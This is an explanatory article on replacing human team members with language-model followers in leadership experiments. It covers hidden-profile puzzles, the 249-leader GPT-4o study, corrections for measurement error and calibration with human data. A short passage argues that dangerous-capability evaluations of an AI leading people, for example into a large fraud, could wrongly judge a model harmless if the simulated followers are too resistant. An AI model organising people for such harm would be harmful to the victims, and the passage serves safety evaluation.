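# Language-model-simulated followers as stand-ins for human teams in leadership tests

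## What a leadership test measures and what a simulated follower is

A leadership test is an experiment that puts a person or an AI system in charge of a small team, gives the team a scored task, and measures how much the score depends on the leader. Researchers use these tests because the ordinary evidence about leaders is poor. To assess leaders, firms rely heavily on the judgment of existing managers, and a manager's track record mixes their own contribution with the quality of their staff.

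The tests need a lot of people in the same place at the same time, so researchers have begun to replace the team members with language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A simulated follower is a language model instructed to act as a team member under the leader taking the test. Some think simulated followers can replace people, while others think they help, provided that researchers correct their results using a smaller set of human results. Sceptics say they provide no evidence about people at all.

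### Why one leader needs several teams

A team may do well because its leader is good, because its members are able, or because these particular people happen to work well together. Testing everyone's skills beforehand makes it possible to account for the members' ability. But if each leader has only one team, no statistical method can distinguish a good leader from a lucky match.

Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, avoided this problem for ordinary team members by assigning each person at random to several teams. They then looked for people whose teams repeatedly scored higher than the members' individual skills predicted. Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025), in *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, applied the method to managers. They first tested 555 people alone on numerical, spatial and analytical problems. Then they formed groups of one manager and two workers to solve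 the same sorts of problem together, with the manager deciding who worked on what. Each team's score was its score on its weakest type of problem, so a team scored lower if its manager failed to notice a bottleneck. Each manager led four randomly drawn teams.

The calculation starts from a prediction:

team score = a × (manager's own score) + b × (workers' own scores) + residual

The weights a and b come from the data, and the residual is how far the team scored above or below its prediction. A manager's contribution is the average residual over that manager's teams. Suppose Ana's four teams have residuals of 6, 3, 5 and 2 points, an average of 4, and Ben's have residuals of 11, −6, −4 and 1, an average of 0.5. If the test had included only each manager's first team, Ben would have placed well ahead of Ana.

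A manager's average over four teams still depends a good deal on luck, because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of teams, so four teams halve it. Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues therefore put little weight on any one manager's figure and instead estimate how widely managers' true contributions vary. They use a multilevel model, which separates differences between managers from differences between one manager's own teams. This spread measures the leader effect, which is how much a team's result changes when another leader takes over. In this experiment, a manager one standard deviation better than average (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average) raised the team's score by 0.22 standard deviations, with everyone's individual skills held constant.

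The experimenters also varied how people became managers. Teams whose managers had most wanted the job scored about 0.1 standard deviations lower than teams whose managers were chosen by lottery, so a study of people who are already in charge could easily mislead. Some evidence suggests that the test measures something real outside the laboratory. Among 73 participants with usable LinkedIn records, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.16 more promotions a year, compared with a base rate of 0.25.

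All this took 39 laboratory sessions of around two hours, with 12 to 18 people present at each, to measure 186 managers.

### The hidden-profile task

A leadership test also needs a task whose result a leader can affect. A common choice is the hidden-profile task, a group puzzle in which each member has some clues that nobody else has, so the group must pool them to find the answer.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example about an evacuation. Four people must choose between West City, East Town and North Hill. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, where hotels stand ready with supplies, and that a tunnel leads to East Town, which offers shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school without privacy, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to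 it. On those facts North Hill looks like the worst choice. Each person then has one private clue:

- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The river and the dam together rule out the bridge, and the truck and the fire together rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which people can still reach by its driveway. No one can work this out from a single private clue, and nobody knows that the others hold different clues.

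People often get such puzzles wrong. In the human groups that Li and colleagues tested, 12.5% of answers were right before discussion and 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% when everyone had all the facts from the start. Groups made up entirely of language models fail in a similar way. The pattern goes back to *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), in which groups of four students tried to pick the best of three candidates for student body president. When every member read the full profiles, 83% of groups chose the strongest candidate. When the experimenters split that candidate's good points among the members, 18% did so, although the instructions warned them that the others might have different information.

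Part of the reason is that a fact known to more members has more chances to come up. Suppose each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact known to one member then comes up 30% of the time, while a fact known to all four comes up unless all of them leave it out, or 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, as summarised in *Consilience* (2026), found that groups do spend substantially more of their discussion on common than on unique information.

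A group can share all its facts and still choose the wrong option. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, gave individuals all the information after they had formed a preference based on part of it. Many stuck to that preference, because people tend to judge facts that contradict their view as weaker than facts that support it. The researchers estimated that almost half of all groups would fail for this reason alone, even if the members exchanged everything they knew. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups with a financial incentive to find the best option still chose an inferior one most of the time.

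A leader can help by asking for the missing clues and by keeping the group from settling on an answer until it has them. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, redesigned the task around that role. A leader works with three followers, who can write to the leader but not to one another. Some clues rule out an option and others are distractors. The leader answers by dividing 100 percentage points among five options, and the score rises as the answer gets closer to the correct split. If the clues eliminate B, C and D and leave A and E equally likely, the perfect answer is 50 points each on A and E.

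This layout narrows what the test measures. The followers cannot talk to each other, so they cannot lead each other into a mistake, and the leader never has to break up a false consensus. The test then mostly measures how well the leader asks questions, manages time and combines the answers.

### Building a simulated follower

A follower in this version of the task reads clues and answers messages, which a language model can do with a simple setup. The researcher writes a text prompt containing the instructions (the model is a member of a team, and the leader will ask questions), the follower's private clues and, optionally, a persona. Each time the leader types a message, a program sends the model the prompt and the conversation so far, shows the leader the model's reply, and adds it to the transcript. This repeats until time runs out. For a team of three, the program can run the same model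 three times, with different clues each time.

The wording of the prompt strongly affects how a simulated follower behaves. *Using customized, conversational AI agents in leadership and management research* (Becker, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) presents a free platform on which researchers can set an agent's name, its opening message, a delay that imitates typing, and its "temperature", which controls how predictable the replies are. In one of the paper's experiments, 191 people each supervised an AI subordinate called Charlie for five minutes. One prompt told Charlie to be resistant, entitled and moody and to make little effort, while the other told it to be friendly and supportive. Supervisors rated the resistant Charlie 2.2 points higher on a five-point scale of resistance. Controlling a subordinate's behaviour in this way is useful for studying supervisors, but the result is not evidence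 of how often real subordinates resist, because the researchers chose Charlie's behaviour in advance.

A persona is a description (age, job, temperament, past answers) that makes the model play a particular kind of person. Some simulated followers have no persona. Weidmann, Xu and Deming, for example, gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a prompt much like the instructions for human participants and did not try to reproduce the variety of human behaviour. Such followers share the model's default manner and differ little except in their clues.

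A one-sentence persona might describe a 52-year-old warehouse supervisor who is patient but blunt. The model fills in the rest from patterns in its training text, so the result is a guess about a type of person and may well be a stereotype.

Researchers can also build a persona from a real person's interview transcript or survey answers. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (Vaid and Whillans, 2026) proposes doing this in layers for consenting employees. The model first receives a demographic description, then the employee's own scores on measures such as work engagement and trust in the team, which make the persona less like a demographic type and more like the individual. Finally, it receives the events of a working day, such as a morning of back-to-back meetings taken from a calendar. This takes much more work than writing a one-sentence persona, but it lets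 researchers compare the simulated person with a real one.

### Three standards for a stand-in

How closely simulated followers must match people depends on the conclusion being drawn. The least demanding standard is ranking validity, the degree to which leaders who score well with simulated followers also score well with human ones. Effect fidelity is how closely the size of the change a leader's action produces in simulated followers matches the change it produces in people. Behavioural fidelity is how closely simulated followers match what people in the same position would say and do, including how much their responses vary.

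A stand-in can have perfect ranking validity and fail the other two. The invented scores below are for three leaders who each take the test twice and begin the second attempt by thanking the team warmly.

| Leader | Human team | Human team, with thanks | Simulated team | Simulated team, with thanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 | 76 | 85 | 85 |
| Ben | 60 | 66 | 80 | 80 |
| Cleo | 50 | 56 | 75 | 75 |

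Both kinds of team rank Ana first and Cleo last. But the thanks add six points with human followers and none with simulated ones, so effect fidelity is absent. Suppose also that the simulated followers list every clue at the first request, while among the human followers one forgets a clue, another answers late and a third argues for the wrong option. Then behavioural fidelity is poor too. The rankings still match because asking good questions separates the three leaders in both settings. They would not match if the leaders differed mainly in warmth.

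Weidmann, Xu and Deming found something like this in an experiment with 249 leaders. The tests with human and simulated followers ranked leaders similarly, but leaders' positive language was more strongly correlated with success in human teams. The experiment didn't assign leaders to use positive language, so this difference is only a hint about effect fidelity. A proper check needs a known effect for the simulated followers to reproduce. Vaid and Whillans suggest testing whether simulated employees reproduce the measured results of past policy changes, and comparing the average and spread of their moods with those of the real employees.

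### Two uses of the test

One use is to select and train human leaders. An employer choosing the best five of fifty candidates needs the test to rank them correctly, but can tolerate simulated followers that behave oddly. Training is more demanding because trainees learn what works on the simulated followers, and without effect fidelity some of those lessons will be wrong.

The other use is to measure whether an AI model could organise people, with the model taking the leader's place. In a related experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) placed GPT-4o as a facilitator in 70 live groups of five working on a hidden-profile task. The groups shared more information than groups without help, but their decisions did not improve significantly, and human facilitators did no better at improving decisions. The result is weak evidence about what a current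 model could do in charge of a team, because a facilitator has no authority and does not make the decision, and GPT-4o is far behind the models of late 2026.

The question matters for safety because a developer may argue that a model is not dangerous if it lacks an ability that a serious harm would require. Some harms require many people, such as a large fraud in which each participant knows only their own part. A model that cannot get people to work together is less likely to cause such a harm. The developer's argument needs an estimate of how well the model would lead real people, which a ranking of leaders does not provide. If simulated followers are more compliant than people, the model will look too capable and raise a false alarm. If they are harder to motivate than people, or quicker to refuse, the model will score too low and pass for harmless, which is the worse error.

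## The case for replacement: the Harvard experiment with 249 leaders

The best evidence that simulated followers can replace people comes from an experiment in which 249 people led both human teams and teams of GPT-4o followers. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents*, compared each person's results in the two settings. The experiment bears directly on ranking validity because it checked the simulated followers against the leader effect in human teams, rather than against survey answers or individual choices, as studies of simulated people often do. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US organisation that circulates new economics research, issued the paper in April 2025 and lists no later version.

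Before collecting data, the researchers registered three predictions: leaders would matter equally in both tests, the same skills and traits would go with success in both, and individuals who did well in one would do well in the other. Registering predictions stops researchers from picking whichever comparison looks good afterwards. The researchers did not register predictions about how leaders talked to their teams, so those results deserve less weight.

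### How the experiment worked

The leaders first took tests alone, covering typing speed, fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar patterns), reading emotions in AI-generated images of faces, and a game about assigning workers to tasks. Each leader also solved three hidden-profile puzzles with all the clues in view and nobody to question. Typing, fluid intelligence and these solo puzzles measured "hard skills", which would help someone do well in the main task even if they had no talent for leading.

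Each leader then ran six human teams and six simulated ones, all with three followers. The human teams came first for 121 leaders and the GPT-4o teams came first for the other 128, with the second session a day or two later. If everyone had started with people, practice would have improved their scores with the simulated teams.

Every puzzle had two questions. In one puzzle about a strange fish, the team had to identify its species and the virus it had. Each question had five possible answers, and each team member held eight clues, four shared with the whole team and four private. One clue was that the fish had no yellow spotted scales, which ruled out the Yellowfish. Another, about the migration of Greenfish, was true but didn't help answer either question.

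The researchers wrote all the puzzles for the study, in two sets of equal difficulty, one for each test. GPT-4o's training data therefore could not have included the solutions. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) list a lack of overlap between study materials and training data as one condition for treating simulated responses as if they were human.

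Leaders divided 100 percentage points among the options, so partly right answers earned credit. When the perfect answer was 50 points each on A and E, a leader one standard deviation above average would typically miss one clue and put 50 points on A, 33 on E and 17 on B. A leader one standard deviation below average would put 28 on A and 18 on each of the others, which is hardly better than guessing. The better leader answered 53% of questions perfectly, and the weaker one 10%.

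Of the 124 leaders who began with human teams, 121 completed both tests, but only 128 of the 207 who began with simulated teams did, a loss of 38%. Part of the reason may be that a human session requires everyone to turn up at the same time. The correlation between the tests comes only from people who finished both, and they may differ from the people who would take a simulated test on its own. Among the finishers, those who began with human teams did slightly better on the solo puzzles and on reading emotions, but the two groups were otherwise similar.

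### The model for the leader effect

The statistical model has two steps:

team score = γ × (leader's hard skills) + residual

residual = a + e

As in the manager experiment, the weight γ (gamma) is estimated from the data, and the residual is what the prediction doesn't explain. The model splits the residual into a, the leader's own contribution, which is the same for all six of their teams, and e, which covers everything that varies between teams, such as quick-witted followers or a lucky guess.

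The model assumes that a and e each follow a bell curve centred on zero. The standard deviation of a, written σₐ, is the leader effect. If σₐ is 0.5, replacing an average leader with one who is one standard deviation better raises the team's score by half a standard deviation. To estimate a leader's total contribution, including hard skills, the researchers leave out the first term. The formula has no term for the followers' skills, so the researchers rely on random assignment to even these out across a leader's six teams.

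The total leader effect was about 0.65 standard deviations, and about 0.55 after the researchers controlled for hard skills. A chart in NBER's *Leadership Skills* (2025), a summary of the study, shows a total effect of roughly 0.67 with simulated followers and 0.61 with human ones, falling to 0.52 and 0.46 with controls. The margins of error overlap, so the first prediction, that leaders would matter about as much in both settings, held up.

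These effects are very large. The equivalent figure in the manager experiment, where each manager led four teams, was 0.22. The design of the task probably explains the difference. Here the leader is the only link between the followers and enters the answer alone, so a poor leader can waste everything the team knows. This makes 0.55 a poor guide to how much leaders matter in general.

The paper also states that the leader's identity alone explains more than half the variation in team scores. Its figures, 57% for simulated teams and 50% for human ones, are too high. With only six teams per leader, some leaders' average scores will be high or low by chance, and this method counts that chance variation as the leader's effect. It would attribute about a sixth of the variation to leaders even if they made no difference. Squaring the leader effects from the NBER chart avoids the problem and gives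 about 45% for simulated teams and 37% for human ones.

### Who did well, and how they talked

The results also supported the second prediction. Fluid intelligence, economic decision-making and reading emotions correlated with success in both tests, while gender, age, ethnicity and education did not. Among the skills, the correlation differed most for reading emotions, at 0.45 in human teams and 0.37 in simulated ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Even among people of equal fluid intelligence, those who read emotions better did better with GPT-4o, which suggests that the simulated test measures more than the ability to solve puzzles.

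The researchers then looked at the leaders' messages. The table shows the change in a leader's score, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each habit. The scores exclude the part that performance on the solo puzzles predicts.

| Leader's habit | Human teams | Simulated teams |
|---|---|---|
| Writing more words | 0.094 | 0.028 |
| Asking more questions | 0.130 | 0.150 |
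| Taking more turns in the conversation | 0.202 | 0.175 |
| Saying "we" and "us" more | 0.172 | 0.156 |
| Expressing more positive emotion | 0.245 | 0.115 |

Good leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their teams, though they did not write noticeably more. That makes sense in a puzzle where the followers hold the missing clues.

The result for "we" is harder to interpret. The more likely explanation is that leaders who say "we" also lead better in other ways. The word itself might make people in a human team feel included and try harder, but it is difficult to see why it would affect a model that already shares its clues on request. If other skills explain the result, the same may be true in human teams, and teaching managers to say "we" might achieve nothing. The experiment did not assign anyone to use the word, so it cannot show whether the word itself helps.

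Weidmann, Xu and Deming also used the simulated test to study leadership itself. People who overrated their own performance were more eager to lead again, with a correlation of 0.29 for simulated teams and 0.27 for human teams. Leaders who judged their own performance accurately tended to do better, with correlations of 0.16 and 0.21, respectively, although the result for simulated teams could be due to chance. The agreement is encouraging, but confidence and self-knowledge are traits of the leaders, who were human in both tests, so simulated followers had little opportunity to distort these results. Agreement would be much harder to achieve for a finding about how followers behave.

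### Correcting the correlation for luck

The third prediction matters most for replacement. The paper's abstract gives the correlation between leaders' scores in the two tests as 0.81. This is a disattenuated correlation, an estimate of what the correlation would be if neither test had measurement error. The correlation between the actual scores was 0.67, which appears in a footnote.

The reason for adjusting is that luck hides real agreement. Suppose two tests measure exactly the same skill, but each score also depends partly on a coin toss. The scores will not match perfectly, even though the skill behind them is identical. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, gives the standard correction, which the psychologist Charles Spearman devised in 1904:

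corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not measurement error. It ranges from 0, when all the variation is error, to 1, when none of it is.

Working backwards from the formula gives the amount of luck the researchers removed. Dividing 0.67 by 0.81 gives 0.83, the square root in the formula. If the two tests are equally reliable, each has a reliability of about 0.83, so about 17% of the variation in leaders' average scores is luck.

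The leader effects provide a rough check on the size of the correction. With human followers the effect was 0.61, and its square, 0.37, is the share of the variation in single-team scores that leaders account for. The other 0.63 is luck, and averaging over six teams divides it by six, so the reliability is 0.37 ÷ (0.37 + 0.63/6), or 0.78. The same calculation for the simulated test gives 0.83, so the correction looks reasonable.

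After controlling for hard skills, the observed correlation was 0.52 and the corrected correlation was 0.69. The implied reliability drops to 0.75 because the control removes some of the real differences between leaders but does not reduce the variation due to luck.

The 0.81 can also be read as a comparison with the best available alternative, repeating the human test. If every leader took that test again with six new teams, the two sets of scores would correlate at about 0.83. Scores from the simulated test correlate with the human scores at 0.67, which is 81% of that.

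This is a strong result, but it is also good evidence that the two tests do not measure quite the same thing. If they did, the corrected correlation would be close to 1. It is 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.72 to 0.88. Squaring 0.81 gives 0.66, so the simulated test misses about a third of the real variation in how well people lead humans on this task, and adding more simulated teams would not recover it.

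### Which figure to rely on

An employer deciding about one candidate has to work with actual scores, luck included. Schumacker warns that the correction does not improve a test's predictive power, so the employer should start from the uncorrected correlation of 0.67. Its square is 0.45, which leaves 55% of the variation in human-team scores unexplained. The typical error in predicting one leader's score is √(1 − 0.45), or about 0.74 standard deviations, compared with 1 for someone who predicts that every leader is average.

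Suppose Dana scores one standard deviation above average with simulated teams. The best forecast is that she will score 0.67 standard deviations above average with human teams. But if scores follow a bell curve, she still has an 18% chance of scoring below average. The simulated and human tests rank two randomly chosen candidates in the same order about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

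A somewhat higher figure is arguably more appropriate. The employer cares how good Dana really is at leading people, not how she would score with six particular human teams, since that score also contains luck. Oswald and Converse, writing about personnel selection, describe a measure called operational validity, which is the correlation between a test as people actually use it and the outcome free of measurement error. Calculating it means correcting only for the human test's reliability, which gives 0.67 ÷ √0.83, or 0.74. The table compares the three versions, assuming both tests are equally reliable.

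| Correlation between the tests | Total contribution | With hard skills held constant |
|---|---|---|
| As observed | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Corrected for luck in the human test only | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Corrected for luck in both tests | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The best figure for forecasting a leader's results with human teams is 0.67, and the best for judging the leader's underlying ability at this task is about 0.74. For leadership apart from cleverness and typing speed, the corresponding figures are 0.52 and 0.60. The 0.81 applies to the scientific question of whether the two tests measure the same ability. It would describe a candidate's result only if that candidate had led an unlimited number of simulated teams. Doubling the number of simulated teams to twelve would raise the 0.74 to about 0.77, if the extra puzzles were equally good and the leader did not tire.

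Corrections have misled personnel researchers before. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues re-examined decades of estimates for hiring tests and found many of them too high, by about 0.2 for cognitive ability. One reason was that researchers had corrected for a narrow range of test-takers in studies where the range was probably not very narrow. Spearman's correction is a different adjustment, but researchers who use it should also report the observed figure prominently alongside the corrected one.

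They also estimate that combinations of one to five common hiring tools, such as structured interviews and integrity tests, have an average operational validity of about 0.47 for predicting performance at work. The simulated test's 0.74 is for predicting performance on more puzzles of the same kind, and almost any test would look good by that standard.

### What the cheaper test buys

The human test cost $114 per participant and needed two researchers to supervise it, while the simulated test cost $23 and ran without supervision. The simulated test also removed the need to bring a large group together at the same time, which for many researchers is a bigger obstacle than the money.

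The simulated test is a good trade-off for screening many candidates. If an employer hired the top tenth of applicants on it, they would average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean with human teams, compared with about 1.75 for the top tenth on the human test itself. Many employers would accept that loss for a test that candidates can take at any time, especially if they would otherwise rely on a manager's hunch.

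Simulated teams are less useful when the decision concerns one person. By the paper's figures, six simulated teams reveal about as much about a leader's ability with people as two human teams would. Even an unlimited number of simulated teams would reveal no more than about three human ones, because the simulated test misses a third of the variation. A sensible compromise would be to screen everyone with simulated teams, then test each shortlisted leader with a few human teams. Researchers can also use a smaller set of human results to correct the simulated scores.

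### Where the evidence stops

Weidmann, Xu and Deming call their test a proof of concept and acknowledge its limits. One is that positive emotion in a leader's messages was more strongly associated with success in human teams than in simulated ones (0.245 against 0.115), as one would expect if encouragement works on people but has little effect on a language model. However, the difference could be due to chance, since it is only about one and a half times its standard error, on a rough calculation that ignores that the same leaders took both tests.

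Some leaders also reported that strong human followers were better to work with than GPT-4o, because they passed on only the useful information and sometimes suggested a better way to approach the puzzle. A leader who is good at spotting such people and taking their advice would benefit in a human team but not in a simulated one. This may account for some of the variation that the simulated test misses.

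The simulated followers, which had no personas, also lacked the variety of real people. A human team might include one person who answers at length, one who barely replies and one who has misread a clue, and handling all three is part of a leader's job. Uniform followers make the test fairer, since no candidate can draw an easy team, but the test then doesn't measure how well a leader adapts to different people.

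Nobody has linked scores on the simulated test to success in real jobs. The manager experiment, which used only human teams, has stronger support of this kind. Besides the link with promotions, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues report a separate study of retail store managers, in which tests of managers' skills strongly predicted sales. A manager one standard deviation better brought in an extra $4.1 million per store each year, an increase of 25%. The simulated test's agreement with the human-team test in the 249-leader experiment doesn't show that it would predict job success as well, because that human-team test used a different task from the manager experiment and hasn't been linked to job records either.

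The experiment's most important limit is its task, which tests how well a leader draws out and combines information but involves little compliance, resistance or motivation. The followers held clues and answered questions. They had no orders to refuse and no reason to prefer one answer over another. The simulated followers also had nothing to gain or lose, so the experiment offers no evidence on whether a leader can get them to work harder.

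This also makes the agreement between the two tests less surprising. The human followers, like the simulated ones, had little to do but report what they knew, and GPT-4o is good at reporting the contents of its prompt. If leaders had needed to persuade a reluctant team to drop a plan it liked, the human followers would have behaved in ways that a cooperative model might not copy, and the correlation could have been much lower. The experiment therefore provides good evidence for replacing people in tests of information-gathering, but little evidence for doing so when followers have their own preferences and may resist the leader.

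Later work has made AI teammates behave in more difficult ways, but without the human benchmark. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (Globerson, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) describes Vantage, a Google system in which a single model writes all the AI teammates' lines and steers the conversation to bring out a particular skill. To assess conflict resolution, the model can make one teammate start a disagreement and keep it going until the person has shown how they deal with it.

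Globerson and colleagues collected 373 conversations from 188 people aged 18 to 25. When the model steered the conversation towards conflict, 85% of conversations contained enough evidence to rate the person's conflict resolution, significantly more than when separate models played the teammates without steering. An automatic rater agreed only moderately with two human experts, about as well as the experts agreed with each other. But the researchers did not put the same people in human teams. They considered it largely impractical to collect reports from managers or teachers, so they checked whether the system could recover the skill levels they had assigned to simulated participants. That check cannot show whether someone who calms a staged argument between AI teammates would also calm one between people.

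## The case for keeping human teams, as a correction or as the only evidence

The 249-leader experiment covered one kind of puzzle, and many researchers who work with simulated people would still keep human teams. Some treat simulation as a cheap first stage and use human results to confirm or correct its findings. Others count only the human results as evidence, because a simulation that matched people in past experiments may not match them in the next one.

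### Simulation as a rehearsal

Vaid and Whillans argue for rehearsing workplace changes in simulation, using the example of a company with three plans for introducing AI tools. The company can try only one plan on its workforce, and it must wait months for the result without learning how the other two would have gone. A randomised trial across offices would compare all three, but such trials cost so much that mostly large firms run them. Vaid and Whillans would instead build simulated copies of consenting employees and run every plan on the same copies. They call the copies "dynamic employee agents" because their moods and habits are meant to change from one simulated workday to the next. The company would drop the plans that went badly and try improved versions of the others on its real staff, who "remain the final arbiters", with less risk of a failed pilot.

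A leadership researcher could work the same way, trying twenty ways of opening a meeting on simulated teams and then testing the best three on human teams.

Vaid and Whillans also say that such a simulation should reproduce the effects of past policy changes, the average and spread of employees' moods, which states, such as engagement and trust, rise and fall together, and how gradually those states change. Checking how gradually they change would catch a fault that averages hide. Simulated followers might have the right average level of trust in their leader but recover it one message after an insult, when people would take a week.

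The article also proposes requiring vendors to test forecasts on data the model has never seen, and to publish their methods and known failures, much as medical researchers register clinical trials. Developers would have to show that the results apply beyond the employees who agreed to take part. People who volunteer may trust management more than their colleagues do, so a policy tuned to them could work badly for everyone else. The article reports no results from these tests.

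A rehearsal is useful only if it separates good ideas from bad ones better than chance. Hullman and colleagues doubt that it can do this reliably for the small effects typical of behavioural research. They cite Cui and colleagues, who used language models to repeat 156 experiments in psychology and management. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none. Suppose a researcher has 100 ideas for running a meeting, ten of which work on people. At those rates, eight of the ten good ideas and 75 of the ninety bad ones would pass the rehearsal, so the proportion of good ideas would be no higher in the shortlist than in the original list.

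That is the worst case, and a researcher who takes forward only the largest simulated effects should do better. In another study that Hullman and colleagues describe, simulations predicted the direction of ten of twelve effects, and both failures were among the smaller effects. A simulated ranking is probably informative when ideas differ widely in their effects and close to useless when they are nearly tied. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories could learn how large the difference needs to be by routinely publishing how they used simulations to choose a study and what the human trial then found.

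If a rehearsal with simulated followers rejects a good idea, human trials can't correct the mistake, because nobody tries the idea on people. For leadership research, this may be a more serious problem than letting through a bad idea, which the human trial will catch. The 249-leader experiment hints that warmth does little for simulated followers. If so, techniques that work through warmth will tend to be dropped before they are tested on people. A sensible precaution is to include a few of the rejected ideas, chosen at random, in the human trial.

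### Repairing the simulation or correcting its results

When simulated people behave oddly, researchers usually try to fix the simulation by writing better prompts, switching to a larger model, adjusting the model's temperature, or training it further on human responses (fine-tuning). Hullman and colleagues call this approach heuristic. It brings the simulation closer to human behavior where human data exist, and researchers then assume that the match also holds where there are none.

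A simulation can be nearly right about every team but badly wrong about the effect being tested. Suppose human teams score 3 points more under friendly leaders than under blunt ones, while simulated teams score 2 points too high under friendly leaders and 2 points too low under blunt ones. These small errors average zero, but the simulated benefit of friendliness is 7 points, more than double the true one. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90% accurate. An analysis that used those labels as if people had assigned them was off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

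Simulated responses could replace human ones without any correction if two conditions held. First, the model must not have trained on the study's scenarios or on others of the kind the researcher wants to generalise to. Unless the scenarios are newer than the training data, this rules out most leading commercial models, because their developers don't publish that data. Second, the model's errors must not change the averages used to calculate the result. Anyone who could confirm this would already know the human answer, and so would have little reason to simulate it.

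Statistical calibration assumes that the simulation is wrong in unknown ways. The researcher tests some leaders with both human teams and simulated followers, then uses their results to correct the final estimate for the simulation's errors. Better prompts and fine-tuning no longer have to guarantee that the estimate is right, but they still make it more precise by bringing the simulation closer to how people behave.

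### How calibration works

Suppose a large employer wants to know how well its managers lead human teams on average. A random sample of n managers take both the human and the simulated test, and another N managers take only the simulated one. A method called prediction-powered inference combines the results:

estimate = human mean of the n + λ × (simulated mean of the N − simulated mean of the n)

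Suppose n is 50 and N is 500. The fifty managers average 60 points with human teams and 78 with simulated ones, while the five hundred average 81 with simulated teams. The simulated test is 18 points too generous, but this doesn't distort the estimate, because the formula only compares simulated scores with each other. The 3-point gap between the simulated averages suggests that the fifty happened to be slightly weaker than the employer's managers in general, so the estimate should be somewhat higher than 60.

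The weight λ (lambda) sets how much of that gap to add. At 0, the simulated tests have no influence, and at 1, the whole gap is added. When the two kinds of score have equal variances, the best value is r × N/(N + n), where r is the observed correlation between leaders' scores in the two tests. Weidmann and colleagues found an r of 0.67, which gives a λ of 0.61 and an estimate of 61.8.

Calibration does not push the estimate up or down on average, however biased the simulation is. Since chance decides which managers take both tests, the two simulated means would be equal over many repetitions, and the term in brackets would average zero. In any one study it offsets part of the luck of the draw, which makes the estimate more precise. With equal variances and the best λ, the variance of the estimate, counting the variance of one leader's score as 1, is:

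variance = (1/n) × (1 − r² × N/(N + n))

Human testing alone would give a variance of 1/n, so the second factor shows how much the simulated tests reduce it. With r at 0.67, r² is about 0.45. As the number of simulated tests grows, N/(N + n) approaches 1 and the variance approaches 0.55/n. Fifty human-tested leaders plus very many simulated tests therefore give about the same precision as 91 human-tested leaders alone (50 ÷ 0.55). The 500 simulated tests in the example already raise the equivalent number to about 84, so running thousands more would add little.

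To measure the effect of a training course, the employer can apply the formula separately to trained and untrained managers and take the difference between the results. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, develop several estimators for such randomised experiments. One uses a different λ for each group, which helps if the simulation predicts results better for trained managers than for untrained ones. Van Loon and Kanopka treat simulated responses as additional measurements, not as substitutes for human data.

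Gains in practice have so far been much smaller than in the leadership example. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The simulated decisions were worth at most 1,275 more human ones, a gain of about 13%. Under the formula, that gain implies a correlation of only about 0.35. A second team, which used 100 human responses to correct simulations of two large surveys, gained up to 14%.

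Part of the explanation is that people often answer the same question differently on another occasion, which makes individual answers hard for any method to predict. The leadership test removes much of this noise by averaging each leader's score over six teams. The simulated test also keeps a real person as the leader, so the model only has to play the followers, whereas in a survey simulation it has to predict the person's own answers.

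### What the correction costs

Whether calibration saves money depends on the price of a simulated test. Weidmann and colleagues put the human test at $114 and the simulated one at $23. The table shows the cheapest ways to match the precision of testing 200 leaders with human teams when r is 0.67.

| Design | Leaders tested with human teams | Leaders tested on simulation only | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
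| Human testing alone | 200 | 0 | $22,800 |
| Mixed, at $23 per simulated test | 155 | 155 | $24,800 |
| Mixed, at $1 per simulated test | 120 | 1,000 | $14,800 |

At $23 per simulated test, the best mixed design costs about 9% more than human testing alone. It saves $5,130 by avoiding 45 human tests but adds $7,130 for simulated tests, because all 310 leaders have to take one, including the 155 who also lead human teams. At $1 per simulated test, the best mixed design costs about 35% less than human testing alone. A price that low is plausible if the leader is an AI system, because there is no person to pay for taking the test.

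With r at 0.67, the mixed design saves money only if a simulated test costs less than about $17. At $23 per simulated test, r would have to exceed about 0.75, which better simulated followers might achieve. If r rose to 0.8, the mixed design would cost about 8% less than human testing alone.

The cost of testing with human teams is also uncertain. The $114 is per participant, and every leader needs three followers. If that figure leaves out the followers' pay, testing one leader could cost up to four times as much, and the mixed design would then be about 20% cheaper even if each simulated test cost $23. Anyone planning such a study should work from their own prices.

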